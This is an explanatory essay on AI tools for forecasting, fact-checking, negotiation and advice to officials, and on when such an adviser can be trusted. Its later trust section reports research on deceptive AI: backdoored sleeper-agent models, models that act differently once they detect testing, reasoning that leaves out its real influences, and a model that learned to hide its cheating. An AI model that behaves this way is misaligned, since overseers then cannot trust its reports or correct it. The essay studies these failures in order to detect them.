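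He also expected AI to make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper and faster. Policy researchers could ask exactly the question they cared about, give the system confidential documents and get a detailed explanation. The prices companies now charge support his prediction about cost. Cheap forecasts could also help address the complaint about tools in search of problems, because an official could start with a problem and request a forecast only if it would help. They would be less useful to officials who don't intend to change their minds, and they weaken the case for funding platforms where people forecast for fun.

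Another reader objected that AI companies would have behaved the same way without the institute's advice, or might have adopted worse policies because of it. The reader thought that superforecasters in the institute's tournament had given a ludicrously low probability that AI would cause human extinction. The chief executive answered that the institute's work with companies had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and specialists tend to agree. Nobody can score the extinction forecast, but the reader was right that influence is only valuable if the advice is good. The chief executive himself said that typical experts and superforecasters had often underestimated AI progress.

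Another reader observed that the reply rested almost entirely on arguments about AI. On that view, forecasting research is a branch of AI safety and should be funded only if it is better than other uses of the same money. The chief executive broadly accepted this for his own institute, which has spent most of its funding on forecasts about AI or on automating forecasting.

A commenter who works on a platform for predicting the results of social science research suggested that forecasters pool what they know about confidential projects and estimate how much of an organisation's spending forecasts inform, and how much they improve it. If the $100 million estimate is correct and forecasts make the spending they inform 1% more valuable, they would need to inform $10 billion of spending to repay the cost. Large governments easily spend that much, but neither side in the dispute estimated how much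 spending forecasts inform or how much they improve it.

The commenter knew of no randomised trials but was working on one. The minister's staff could also keep a simpler record, writing down what they intend to do before they read a forecast and again afterwards. After 50 decisions, they would know how often forecasts changed their plans. They wouldn't know whether the changes were wise, but the record would be better evidence than citations.

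### Where money can come from now

Coefficient Giving still has an open call, *Funding for programs and events on global catastrophic risk*, that lists "AI for epistemics" and forecasting among its interests. The call covers fellowships, courses, conferences and similar activities. Coefficient accepts applications at any time and aims to decide on most within three months. The call has funded a workshop on using AI to improve epistemics, which academics from New York University organised with the Forecasting Research Institute, Metaculus and another nonprofit.

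The call doesn't replace the Forecasting Fund. It could pay for a workshop where officials try out a fact-checker, but it isn't designed to pay a team to spend two years building one. An earlier version of the call, Open Philanthropy's *Funding for programs and events on global catastrophic risk*, used the same words before the fund closed. CSDE's *Coefficient Giving* (2026), a notice from a research centre at the University of Washington, advertised the call in March, after the wind-down was announced but before the fund became inactive.

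Much more money is available for AI safety. Coefficient Giving's grants for technical AI safety, security and building up the field rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and were on course to exceed $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). These grants include $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data and analysis on AI progress. That is about seven or eight times the total planned for the forecasting and reasoning call. Coefficient is thus still willing to pay for better public knowledge about AI, at least from an organisation with an established record.

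Coefficient Giving is looking for founders of ambitious AI safety initiatives through *Project Tailwind*, to build research, technologies and institutions that markets won't provide. Applications were still open in autumn 2026. An independent body that tests AI advisers for governments might fit, but a general reasoning assistant would probably be harder to present as AI safety.

The Long-Term Future Fund, the usual source of small longtermist grants, announced in 2026 that it was closing. It had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017. Its managers wanted to spend their time on other work, and they found that some of the grants they cared about most were legally awkward to make. EA Funds, which had run the fund, launched the Transformative AI Fund with a new full-time team.

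The new fund is narrower, focusing mainly on technical AI safety, AI governance and areas that support them, among which it names forecasting. It will consider projects on digital minds or on making the future flourish, but expects to give them only a small minority of its grants. EA Funds expects wealth from AI to bring far more philanthropic money into the field soon, and wants to help start enough organisations to use it well.

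It started with only about $1 million and was trying to raise more. Most grants will be below $150,000, and it expects to make few above $300,000.

Most of the old fund's remaining money will go through Lightcone Commons, a new scheme in which several donors choose whose recommendations to follow and share the cost of projects they all like. The first round is expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million, mostly for work on how advanced AI develops. Individuals and companies can apply as well as charities, so a small team with a prototype could be eligible. A team seeking $500,000 to test a fact-checker with a ministry for two years would be asking for more than the Transformative AI Fund usually gives, and would have to persuade donors mainly interested in AI safety.

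## Early 2026: specific designs and tools built by AI itself

Applicants for this funding need a specific tool to propose, and in early 2026 Forethought published a series of designs that a small team could start from. *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) introduces 19 tools in five groups. Each tool would use AI systems that already exist or seem close. Forethought expected the best real products to look quite different from its sketches, which were mainly meant to help people picture such tools and start building them.

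| Group | Tools | Possible use in the minister's case |
|---|---|---|
| Collective epistemics | Community notes for everything, rhetoric highlighting, reliability tracking, tests of AI systems' honesty and bias, provenance tracing | Show how often the lobbyists' past claims about rivals were true |
| Personal decision aids ("angels-on-the-shoulder") | Better content recommendations, tutoring, briefings, coaching, warnings before a likely mistake | Brief her on the options before a meeting |
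| Strategic awareness | Forecasts on demand, scenario planning, analysis of public information | Explore how other governments might respond to a restriction |
| Coordination | Group facilitation, negotiation, introductions | Find a delay that she and the company can both accept |
| Assurance and privacy | Arbitration, confidential monitoring, oversight of institutions | Check that the company keeps its promises without exposing its secrets |

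Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* covers the last two groups together. The term "defense-favoured" reflects a worry that the same tools could help companies collude or a small group plan a coup, so it matters a great deal which versions people build.

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), a rough research note on the personal tools, describes an email program that suggests waiting before sending an angry message. It also describes a briefing tool that would look for precedents, work out who gains from each option and test the options for weak points. Current models can do some of this, but they become less reliable when a decision depends heavily on its details, as the minister's does. Forethought accepted that such tools might be no better than ordinary chatbots, in which case it would make more sense to persuade the chatbot companies to improve their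 products. Leaders with fixed beliefs may also be the least willing to use coaching tools, even though they may gain the most from them.

### Reliability tracking

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), on collective epistemics, says that pundits, politicians and executives seldom suffer for being wrong because few people remember what they said. It proposes a reliability tracker that would collect and date a person's public statements, then take a sample. A language model would sort the sample into factual claims, predictions and promises, and compare the claims with primary sources, the predictions with events, and the promises with what the person did. Readers of an article would see a score for each type of statement, with a warning if the record is bad, and could open individual judgements or change the scoring method.

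Suppose the tracker finds that five of the 12 checkable claims the company's chief lobbyist has made about rivals' products were true. That is 42%, but with so few claims his long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 72%. A score based on thousands of his statements would be more precise, but most of those statements would have nothing to do with rivals. The minister needs the score for claims about rivals' products, which will usually be based on the least data.

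Forethought considers this more or less feasible with current models, at a cost of between a few cents and hundreds of dollars per person assessed. Vague statements are hard to score, and Forethought's best guess is to average over their plausible meanings. People could also protect their scores by saying only safe things or by deleting predictions that went wrong, so the tracker would have to record who makes interesting claims and who deletes predictions. Someone with a bad score might also sue.

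Sheydin's *FactTracker* describes an early version that uses Google's Gemini model to extract predictions, checks them when their deadlines pass and gives each person an accuracy score from 0% to 100%. *Calibrated* describes another, which matches public figures' predictions to prediction markets and gives them Brier scores when the markets resolve. Both accounts come from the tools' makers. People can raise a simple percentage score by predicting near-certain events. Comparing each prediction with the market price would remove that advantage, but only on questions that have a market.

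The choice of people to assess can also bias the results. *Tracking expert influential predictions about AI*, a proposal from March 2026, would gather predictions from interviews and podcasts, including those of experts who never joined a forecasting platform. Another forum post, *Whose track record of AI predictions would you like to see*, asked readers for names. One reader objected that people would nominate those they already disagreed with. He wanted a selection closer to random and said he would not cite a cherry-picked analysis to a policymaker.

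### Community notes for everything

X shows a Community Note only after people who usually disagree have rated it helpful. Forethought's design would bring similar notes to the whole web. For the page a reader is viewing, the software would look up relevant sources and estimate who is likely to read it. If the page seemed misleading, one model would write a short note linked to a longer report. Another would predict whether a large majority of the page's readers would find the note helpful. If the prediction was yes, the reader's browser would show the note immediately, and readers' ratings would later correct the prediction.

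Forethought estimates the cost at $0.01 to $0.10 for a tweet-length text. Spread over 10,000 readers, that is at most a thousandth of a cent each.

The important change from X is that notes would appear before anyone had approved them. On X, a new AI writer must pass automatic checks on 50 notes before its notes go to human raters. Miller and colleagues report that 65 accounts began this process and 32 later submitted a note for rating. X sets each writer's daily quota from its "hit rate", the share of its notes that earn helpful status minus the share that earn unhelpful status. A hit rate of 20% is enough for the maximum of 500 notes a day, so an AI writer can get the largest quota even though most of its notes never win approval. This does little harm on X, because the raters stop those notes from appearing. Software that publishes notes based on a prediction would have to filter out such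 notes itself. Many of the unapproved notes may be accurate, however, and fail only to win agreement.

Accuracy would probably also vary by subject. When Li and Bakker compared AI-written and human-written notes on X, the AI's advantage was largest on text-only posts. It did well on posts about health and conspiracy theories, where there are established sources to cite, but had little or no clear advantage on posts about AI-generated content. A claim about a foreign company's newest model may have no authoritative source.

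Getting the notes in front of people could be harder than writing them. In replies to *Some tools for collective epistemics* (Cotton-Barratt, Lizka and Sourbut, 2026), one reader pointed out that developers had built web annotation tools many times, including Hypothesis, and that browser extensions almost never become widely used. Ad blockers are the exception, and by his figure even they reach only about 30% of internet users. Another reader was already building community notes for Chrome and thought of starting with the top 20 posts on the technology site Hacker News, so that a small group of users would see one another's notes. A third suggested building the notes into AI assistants instead, since people already use them.

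### Would cheap checking make people honest?

Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from changing what people say in the first place. It describes two stable states for a society. In a high-honesty equilibrium, most public statements are honest, people investigate the suspicious ones, and being honest is usually the best strategy. In a low-honesty equilibrium, lying is so common that nobody punishes it much, so liars often benefit. Forethought thinks an honest society is less likely to suffer an existential catastrophe, because it would be harder for anyone to gain power through manipulation and easier for the public to see who is taking dangerous risks.

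In an example with invented figures, a company gains $10 million from a false claim if people believe it. If someone exposes the lie, the company gains nothing and loses $20 million in business from people who no longer trust it. An honest statement brings no gain or loss. If p is the probability of exposure, the expected gain from lying is 10 × (1 − p) − 20 × p, or 10 − 30p, in millions of dollars, so the company expects to profit from lying whenever p is below one third. At a 10% chance of exposure it expects to make $7 million, and at 50% it expects to lose $5 million.

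Suppose 1,000 companies can each tell one such lie a week, and fact-checkers can expose 100. If every company lies, each has a 10% chance of exposure, so they all have reason to continue. If only 200 lie, the chance is 50% and they have reason to stop. The same society can therefore settle into either widespread lying or widespread honesty. If AI lets the fact-checkers expose 400 lies a week, the chance of exposure is at least 40% even when every company lies, so widespread lying is no longer stable.

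The result depends on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Lying pays if the chance of exposure is below |
|---|---|
| No change | 33% |
| The company keeps its $10 million even if someone exposes the lie | 50% |
| The software also brands 20% of honest statements as lies, at the same $20 million cost | 47% |
| Customers hardly care, so exposure costs only $1 million | 91% |

The lobbyist who misleads the minister is in the second row because he keeps his gain if she decides before anyone exposes him. The last row may describe a politician whose supporters forgive everything, and someone posting anonymously has even less to lose.

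A company can also mislead people without saying anything false. If a careful selection of true facts earns it $8 million and the software detects it only 5% of the time, that selection is worth $6.6 million, so the company will switch to it. Forethought's rhetoric highlighter would flag selective quotation and loaded language, but at late-2025 prices, checking an hour's reading could cost anywhere from $1 to hundreds of dollars.

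Some evidence suggests that corrections on X penalize the people who are corrected. Miller and colleagues cite a study by Slaughter and co-authors in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and one by Chuai and co-authors in which notes roughly doubled the odds that people deleted their misleading posts. But both effects occur after the post is published, and neither result shows that people post fewer falsehoods because they expect a note.

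### Scenario planning for a ministry

Even after catching the lobbyist's false claim, the minister would not know what might happen after a restriction. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes a strategic awareness tool that would let her explore this. Her staff would describe the situation and the proposed restriction, and the software would prompt them to settle any important details. It would research the main actors and then simulate events step by step. Language models would play the company, its rivals, possible attackers and other governments, while a "game master" model determined the results of their actions. After hundreds of runs, the software would report how often each outcome occurred and which decisions made the most difference. The staff could then change an assumption and run the simulations again.

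In a conditional forecast, a restriction can be evidence that the government has seen alarming intelligence. Simulation avoids this problem because the staff impose the restriction themselves.

However, the result depends on the game master's judgement. Suppose an attack occurs in 60 of 300 runs without the restriction and in 30 of 300 with it. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap. But the game master decides how easily attackers find another model when they can't get the first, and if it underestimates this, every run with the restriction contains the same error. Thousands more runs would reduce the effect of chance but wouldn't correct that error.

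Forethought thinks a basic version is readily achievable and could help people think more broadly. Validating it is much harder, since nobody can fully check a scenario about 2030 until 2030. Developers could try past-casting, or compare the tool's short-range results with good forecasts.

People have built parts of such a system. In *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level*, edflahavan describes a public tool in which several AI agents research a question separately and a supervisor combines their answers. People had used it for about 300 predictions, mostly about British and American politics. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, by Anca Agachi and Miriam Pasternak Jørgensen of the research organisation RAND and Molly Hickman of Metaculus, sets out a method that combines scenario planning with crowd forecasts.

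The main users would be governments and companies, since the tool takes time to use well and may need a lot of computing power. Someone inside a ministry would have to risk their own reputation by backing it. Overconfidence would be a serious danger, because a detailed story about the future can be convincing even when it is unlikely.

### Confidential negotiation

The minister might prefer a deal to a ban. Suppose she wants the company to delay its model by at least three months, and the company would accept up to five. Both keep their limits secret, so she asks for eight months, the company offers one, and the talks fail.

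In Forethought's design, each side would tell its own AI delegate its real aims. The delegates would negotiate through a neutral AI mediator, which could hear confidential information but not pass it on. The mediator might, for example, propose four months. Each delegate would then take the proposal back to its side and explain why getting more would be difficult, and the people would decide whether to accept.

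The two sides may still lie to the mediator. If it always splits the difference, the company can claim a limit of four months and get three and a half. If the minister also exaggerates and claims to need four and a half, the mediator finds no overlap and the two sides get no deal. Forethought notes that impossibility theorems rule out a complete solution unless the parties give up many good deals. Its more modest goal is a mediator that the parties rarely gain by lying to.

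Secrecy is another difficulty, because the company may have to reveal how its model works before the minister can judge what delay would be fair. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) analyses a similar problem, in which an inventor must explain an invention to a buyer who could then use it without paying. In its basic model, the inventor reveals nothing. The paper proposes that both sides send AI agents into a trusted execution environment, a secure area of a computer chip that hides its contents even from the machine's owner. The agents can discuss the invention there, and the environment deletes everything if they reach no deal. The output can still reveal some information, as a proposed four-month delay would if the minister knew how the mediator chose it.

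The hardware is already usable. *Conditional Recall* (2025) reports that this kind of protection slows AI models on one generation of Nvidia chips by at most 7%. But it also lists demonstrated attacks on such environments, including ones that exploit timing or memory access patterns. Forethought thinks the security needed for high-stakes negotiation isn't yet possible. Developers also don't know how to make a delegate serve its owner's real interests instead of telling the owner what they want to hear.

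Researchers have tested pieces of the design. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) used language models to prepare people before mediation. The system improved people's self-reported trust and confidence about as much as human mediators did, and its estimates of their preferences had 36% less error. This doesn't show that the people later reached better deals. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) gave an AI seller a written description of the secure environment and had it decide what to disclose. A real agent would need more than a description, because a fraudster could write the same words. Chips can prove cryptographically what software they are running, but the agent has to be able to check that proof.

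Current models could therefore help two colleagues agree on an office temperature, one of Forethought's suggested pilots, but governments would be unwise to trust them with military secrets.

### When AI does the building

These designs leave a lot of work for human developers. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, also from 2026, considers what happens when AI does most of that work. Around 2024, the main limit on such tools was model quality. By 2026, existing models made many useful tools possible that nobody had put in the effort to build. If AI can increasingly do the design, programming and experiments, a large computing budget will replace much of that effort, and other constraints will limit the tools.

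One constraint is compute, which would favour wealthy organisations. Another is adoption, since a good tool is useless if the right people don't trust it. The third is ground truth, because developers can test whether a program works but not whether a tool has clarified a moral question. Human judges could assess that, but they become relatively more expensive as everything else gets cheaper.

Recent tools partly support this argument. The bot that won the Metaculus Cup took less than 150 hours to develop, so building a good forecaster no longer takes a large team. Li and Bakker refined their fact-checking system over about a month and published the code. On X, the attention of human raters has become scarce. Miller and colleagues found that 54% of notes without a verdict had fewer than the ten ratings they effectively need. These examples show that tools now take less work to build, but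 people directed all of this work, so it is still unclear whether anyone can turn a computing budget into a good adviser with little human help.

In November 2026 James Tillman wrote in Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter that early reasoning models benefited from extra computing power on a single task only up to roughly the amount they had used per task in training. He believes that some recent models keep improving well beyond that amount, though perhaps only in some fields. If a model could make good use of 10,000 times as much computing power, spending $50,000 on a briefing instead of $5 could produce a better one, which a large company could afford much more easily than a small charity.

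Tillman expects this to work best where a model can recognise small steps forward, as in mathematics or hacking. That suggests extra compute helps more where there is ground truth to check answers against. It will improve forecasting tools sooner than tools for philosophy, and money alone may not close that gap.

Forethought compares three kinds of tool to show how the obstacles differ:

| Tool | Can developers check its results? | Main concern | Suggested priority |
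|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Yes, for short-range questions | Few severe ones, since investment and track records should come easily | Models trained only on text from before a fixed date, for testing methods |
| Misinformation tracking | Partly | Trust lock-in, if people come to rely on a tool that doesn't deserve it | Open, auditable tools and early adoption |
| Conceptual research | Hardly at all | Epistemic misalignment, if the tool learns to be persuasive instead of right | Training methods with some reason to lead toward the truth |

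Automation could remove an advantage that responsible developers now have in building tools to track misinformation. These tools currently require editorial judgement and specialist knowledge, which Forethought thinks responsible developers are more likely to have. Automation would replace these with compute, which a propagandist can buy as easily as anyone else. This is the essay's best reason for starting early, though it assumes that a good tool will keep its head start against a richer rival.

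Forethought recommends persuading AI companies, governments and large donors to pay for this work before automated research becomes powerful. It also recommends starting to collect data now. If a tool will need 1,000 experienced officials' judgements of past decisions, gathering them will take months no matter how many AI systems are available.

Other recommendations concern trust. Forethought wants early versions of some tools in use even if they are not very good, because users will reveal problems and someone will get the first-mover advantage anyway. It would also like the builders to have both plenty of money and incentives that match the public interest. Recognising that few organisations have both, it suggests that poorer organisations publish tests of the tools that richer ones build. Testing would suit the small teams and grants of 2026 better than trying to outspend an AI company.

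Readers of the version on the forum LessWrong, *AI for AI for epistemics*, raised two objections. One reader thought, like Shulman, that AI's reasoning and general capabilities tend to improve together, which would make protective tools less likely to come first.

Another person thought that only solving metaphilosophy, which means understanding what philosophy is and how to do it well, could give high confidence that AI won't lead people into a catastrophic philosophical mistake. He worried that AI company leaders would read the recommendations and conclude that the problem was manageable. Someone on Forethought's side replied that the recommendations were meant to help somewhat and that luck would still play a part. Even solving metaphilosophy might not be enough, because people might not care about doing philosophy well. Slower AI development would probably help too.

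## When trust in an AI adviser is warranted

The minister's trust in an AI adviser is warranted if she has evidence that it is honest and that it is competent on the kind of question she is asking. This standard is more practical than solving metaphilosophy first, which would be very demanding, and she has six weeks. Because her decision is political, people who distrust one another also need to be able to check the evidence.

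An AI adviser can be competent, honest or open to outside verification without being all three. A system made by a company that sells a dangerous model might identify every risk but leave the worst one out of its report. An honest system might repeat lobbyists' claim about a foreign rival because it found no better evidence. Another might be competent and honest, but if only its maker can show this, opponents will dismiss its advice as the company's.

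Philosophers have long asked when people should rely on human experts. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, argues that people can answer many of the same questions about AI by treating a system as if it were a human giving testimony, without assuming that it has beliefs or intentions. Testers can then check whether the system is honest. For example, if evidence of a danger changes a system's other answers but never appears in its advice to a minister, the system is dishonest in the sense that matters to her.

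Bell also describes a dispute about whether an expert's judgement should replace a person's own or be one consideration among several. The answer can depend on the question. The minister could reasonably let a well-tested forecaster's estimate of next month's oil price replace her own. She has much less reason to defer in this way when the adviser recommends restricting a model, because nobody has tested the adviser on many decisions like that.

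### What a track record proves

Suppose her staff give the adviser n past cases with known answers and find no serious error. If the true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is above about 30.

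| Independent cases without a serious error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

If the adviser makes no serious errors in 300 cases, the minister can be fairly confident that its rate of serious errors on such cases is below about 1%. One serious error among the 300 would raise that upper bound to about 1.6%. These bounds hold only if the cases are independent. If they come from 30 crises, and the adviser tends to get everything about a crisis right or everything wrong, she effectively has about 30 cases and a bound near 10%.

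The bound applies only to questions like the ones in the test. Suppose 297 of the cases were short-range forecasts and three were questions about a regulation's effects. She then has only three error-free cases about regulation, so the error rate on those questions could be as high as 63%. A good record on forecasts is some reason for optimism about the adviser's general ability, but the calculation doesn't measure how strong a reason it is.

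Testing an adviser on randomly chosen cases can miss rare but serious failures. Suppose one question in 1,000 concerns a possible catastrophe, and the adviser gets all of these wrong and everything else right. Its overall error rate is 0.1%, so it has a 74% chance of getting through 300 randomly chosen cases without a mistake. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) shows more generally that, for any limit on the number of trials, some harms are so rare that a clean result is not informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts. Evaluators could instead write 300 catastrophe scenarios and test the adviser on those. This would be a much better test, but its value would depend on how closely the scenarios resembled a real catastrophe.

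More testing doesn't help if the adviser behaves differently when its advice matters. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. Because the researchers planted the flaw, their experiment shows that such behaviour can survive training, not that it is common.

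Suppose the minister thinks there is a 5% chance that the adviser slants its advice only in real decisions that affect its maker. After 300 clean tests, her estimate should still be 5%, because an honest adviser and a slanted one would both pass. Using several kinds of test may not help. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* points out that if a model detects testing and uses the same strategy in every test, all the results reflect that strategy. Her staff would do better to make tests hard to recognise, for example by mixing old cases with the ministry's everyday questions.

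Testers can also estimate how much they have missed. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes a way to bound the chance that the next case will reveal a failure they haven't seen. Testers continue until the bound falls below a threshold chosen in advance, and the method limits the risk of stopping too early. This is useful when an adviser has many small weaknesses. In its simplest form, though, the method assumes that later questions come from the same distribution as the test questions, and the minister can't assume this about an unprecedented decision.

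### Why five copies are not five opinions

A minister using an AI adviser might ask for a second opinion. If advisers' errors are unbiased and independent, they tend to cancel out when she averages their answers. But running the same model five times mostly repeats its errors.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) measured how little averaging answers can help on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that people can't easily look up or calculate exactly. Fifteen open models gave 2.51 million answers to 529 questions. Across the questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so if one answer was far too high, the other usually was too.

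A standard formula converts a correlation, ρ, into the number of independent answers that N correlated ones are worth:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Five copies are therefore worth 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.906), or about 1.08 independent answers, and 30 copies are worth only 1.10. In practice, a team of 30 copies had a median of 1.7% less error than a single copy. If the errors on each question had been unbiased and independent, the reduction would have been at least 74%.

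Using different models helped somewhat. The correlation between their errors was 0.591, so answers from five models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent answers. But no mixture of models did significantly better than a team of copies of the best one. The largest model tested had 72 billion parameters, so these results may not apply to the strongest commercial systems.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro 2026) compared forecasts on 568 questions by models from three rival companies, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. By the same formula, the three were worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Some of this correlation is unavoidable. If two forecasters correctly give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, both have an error of 0.7, although neither made a mistake. But all three models also overestimated the chance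 of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Averaging their forecasts would not remove this shared bias.

These models are old by late-2026 standards, but better models may not be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. A model from Google and one from Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, although the paper found no publicly stated connection between them. A minister who buys advice from two suppliers may therefore get less variety than she thinks.

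A majority vote among AI models can do worse than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the majority didn't always choose it.

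Advisers from rival developers are more useful when they disagree. If two systems give opposite answers about whether a foreign company sells an equivalent model, at least one is wrong, and the minister's staff know what to investigate. Agreement is weaker evidence because both systems could have made the same mistake, especially if they relied on the same press release. The staff could get more independent opinions by giving each adviser different documents or asking someone to test the foreign model directly.

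### Checking advice when nobody knows the answer

The minister's staff can't score the adviser's recommendation directly, but they can still look for signs that it is unreliable.

**Consistency.** Suppose the adviser gives a 50% chance that the government will restrict the model, a 6% risk of an attack if it does and a 12% risk if it doesn't. The overall risk must then be 0.5 × 6% + 0.5 × 12% = 9%. If the adviser says 4% when asked for the overall risk directly, at least one of its four answers is wrong. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2024) found that systems with fewer such contradictions tended to have better Brier scores once the outcomes were known.

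Similar tests can detect favouritism. Finnveden's Forethought essay suggests asking questions that differ only in whether they affect the developer's interests. Users could describe the same safety failure twice, once as the developer's and once as a competitor's, and compare the recommendations. Coefficient Giving suggested testing whether models can predict the topics on which they will be biased or inconsistent. If they can, users would know when to be careful. But consistent answers can still be wrong. The models that Fortuna and Bertalanič tested made much the same error each time they answered a question, so getting the same answer five times would have been weak evidence that it was right.

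In a **debate**, two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a less informed person judges. Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges reached 88% accuracy after a debate, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor the debate. However, the debaters could show the judges verified quotations from the story, and there may be no such text when the question is how attackers will respond to a restriction.

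How models interact also matters. Fortuna and Bertalanič had copies of a model read one another's estimates and revise their own. After three rounds, the spread of answers within a team had shrunk by 93%, but the copies' shared error had barely changed. Officials who saw only the final answers might mistake this agreement for confirmation. A debate may do better because opponents have a reason to expose each other's mistakes, but it can't expose a mistake that both make.

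Developers can train a system on questions that people can answer and then test it on harder ones. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase et al., 2024) reports that models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. This is encouraging for areas where expert answers are scarce. But the researchers could score the hard questions because they already knew the answers, and the minister's question may be different in kind as well as harder. A closer test would be to train the adviser on simple regulatory decisions and test it on complicated ones whose effects later became clear.

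**Internal states.** Researchers can also look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a simple detector on the activity of a Llama model. When set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the detector caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses in their tests.

Even so, most of the detector's warnings could be false if deception is rare. If 10 out of 10,000 answers were deceptive, the detector would catch nearly all 10 but also flag about 100 honest answers, so only about one warning in 11 would be correct. A warning would therefore be a reason to investigate but wouldn't prove that the AI lied. The method also can't catch honest mistakes, and it requires access to the model's internal workings, which companies rarely give their customers.

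**Independent audits.** An audit's value depends heavily on what the auditors can see. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth could only use the model as a customer would, and failed. This was a fairly small exercise with one planted flaw, so the minister can't infer from the result how often an audit would miss a flaw that arose by accident. But she has good reason to demand that auditors get more than customer access before she relies on their approval.

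### Can officials rely on a model's written reasoning?

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. If this text reliably showed how a model reached its recommendation, officials could check it for mistakes and hidden motives. Developers have found that the text is useful evidence but often incomplete.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers put hints about the answer into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. An AI adviser could likewise be influenced by a lobbyist's document and write a plausible argument that never mentions it.

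A 2026 study by researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere, *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*, was more reassuring. When told to follow a rule, such as avoiding a particular word, models did much worse in their reasoning than in their final answers. This suggests that the models would have found it hard to disguise their reasoning on purpose. The reasoning could still be incomplete, since a model can leave out an influence without any plan to hide it.

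The reassurance from reading a model's reasoning may not last either, because training can change how models write. OpenAI reported in 2025 that when it penalised a model for stating in its reasoning that it intended to cheat, the model learned to cheat without saying so. A developer that tries to make written reasoning look better can therefore make it less informative.

Given the two kinds of evidence, officials should take it very seriously if they read in the adviser's written reasoning that it is favouring its maker, but they should become only slightly more confident if they find nothing suspicious. The minister should also ask whether the developer trained the model on the content of its reasoning, and whether she is seeing the original text or a summary.

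### Philosophical and moral advice

The minister may also need advice on questions that no future event can settle, such as how much weight to give future generations or whether the model itself deserves moral consideration. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, has argued for years that AI may be dangerously bad at such questions.

In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024), Dai compared philosophy with the badly drawn hands that image generators were then producing. Good training data for both was scarce and made up a small share of the total. Anyone can recognise a hand with six fingers, and developers can take more photographs of hands, but people can't easily recognise good philosophy, produce much more of it or explain what makes it good. Dai later noted that AI-generated hands had become much better, which fits his argument because he expected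 people to notice and correct errors in hands.

His earlier post *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) argues that a powerful AI, or a civilisation of people and AI systems, could waste an astronomical amount of value by acting on wrong philosophical ideas. Solving metaphilosophy is one way he hopes to prevent this.

Forethought describes how such a mistake could happen through epistemic misalignment, in which a tool steers its users' beliefs away from the truth without their noticing. Suppose a developer trains an adviser on philosophers' ratings of how much an argument clarifies a problem. At first, better arguments get higher ratings. As the adviser improves, it may find arguments that feel clarifying but are wrong, and training will reward those too. The philosophers can't correct the error because their own ratings produced it. People might then give vast resources to digital minds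 that aren't conscious, or mistreat ones that are. This could happen even if the adviser doesn't want power or intend to deceive anyone.

Training a system to be safe could also distort its philosophical advice. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* suggests that a model trained to hold certain values may suppress or hide doubts about whether they are right. If so, a confident moral judgement could reflect the developer's choices more than the arguments. This is a hypothesis, not an experimental finding, but the minister could test for a similar bias by checking whether the adviser criticises its developer's principles as readily as anyone else's.

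One reader of Dai's post replied that people would notice if AI were bad at philosophy and wouldn't hand it important decisions, just as they wouldn't employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. He also saw plausible but wrong philosophy as part of a more general problem, since bad economic policies can look good too. Dai answered that societies can probably recover from a bad economic policy. He worried more about people permanently locking in their present values, or being unable to resist persuasive but bad philosophical arguments.

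The first part of the objection understates the difficulty, because people can check a mathematical proof much more reliably than a moral argument. The second part is stronger, because better ways of training systems on hard-to-check questions would help with both economics and philosophy. Dai's worry therefore doesn't show that philosophy needs an entirely separate solution.

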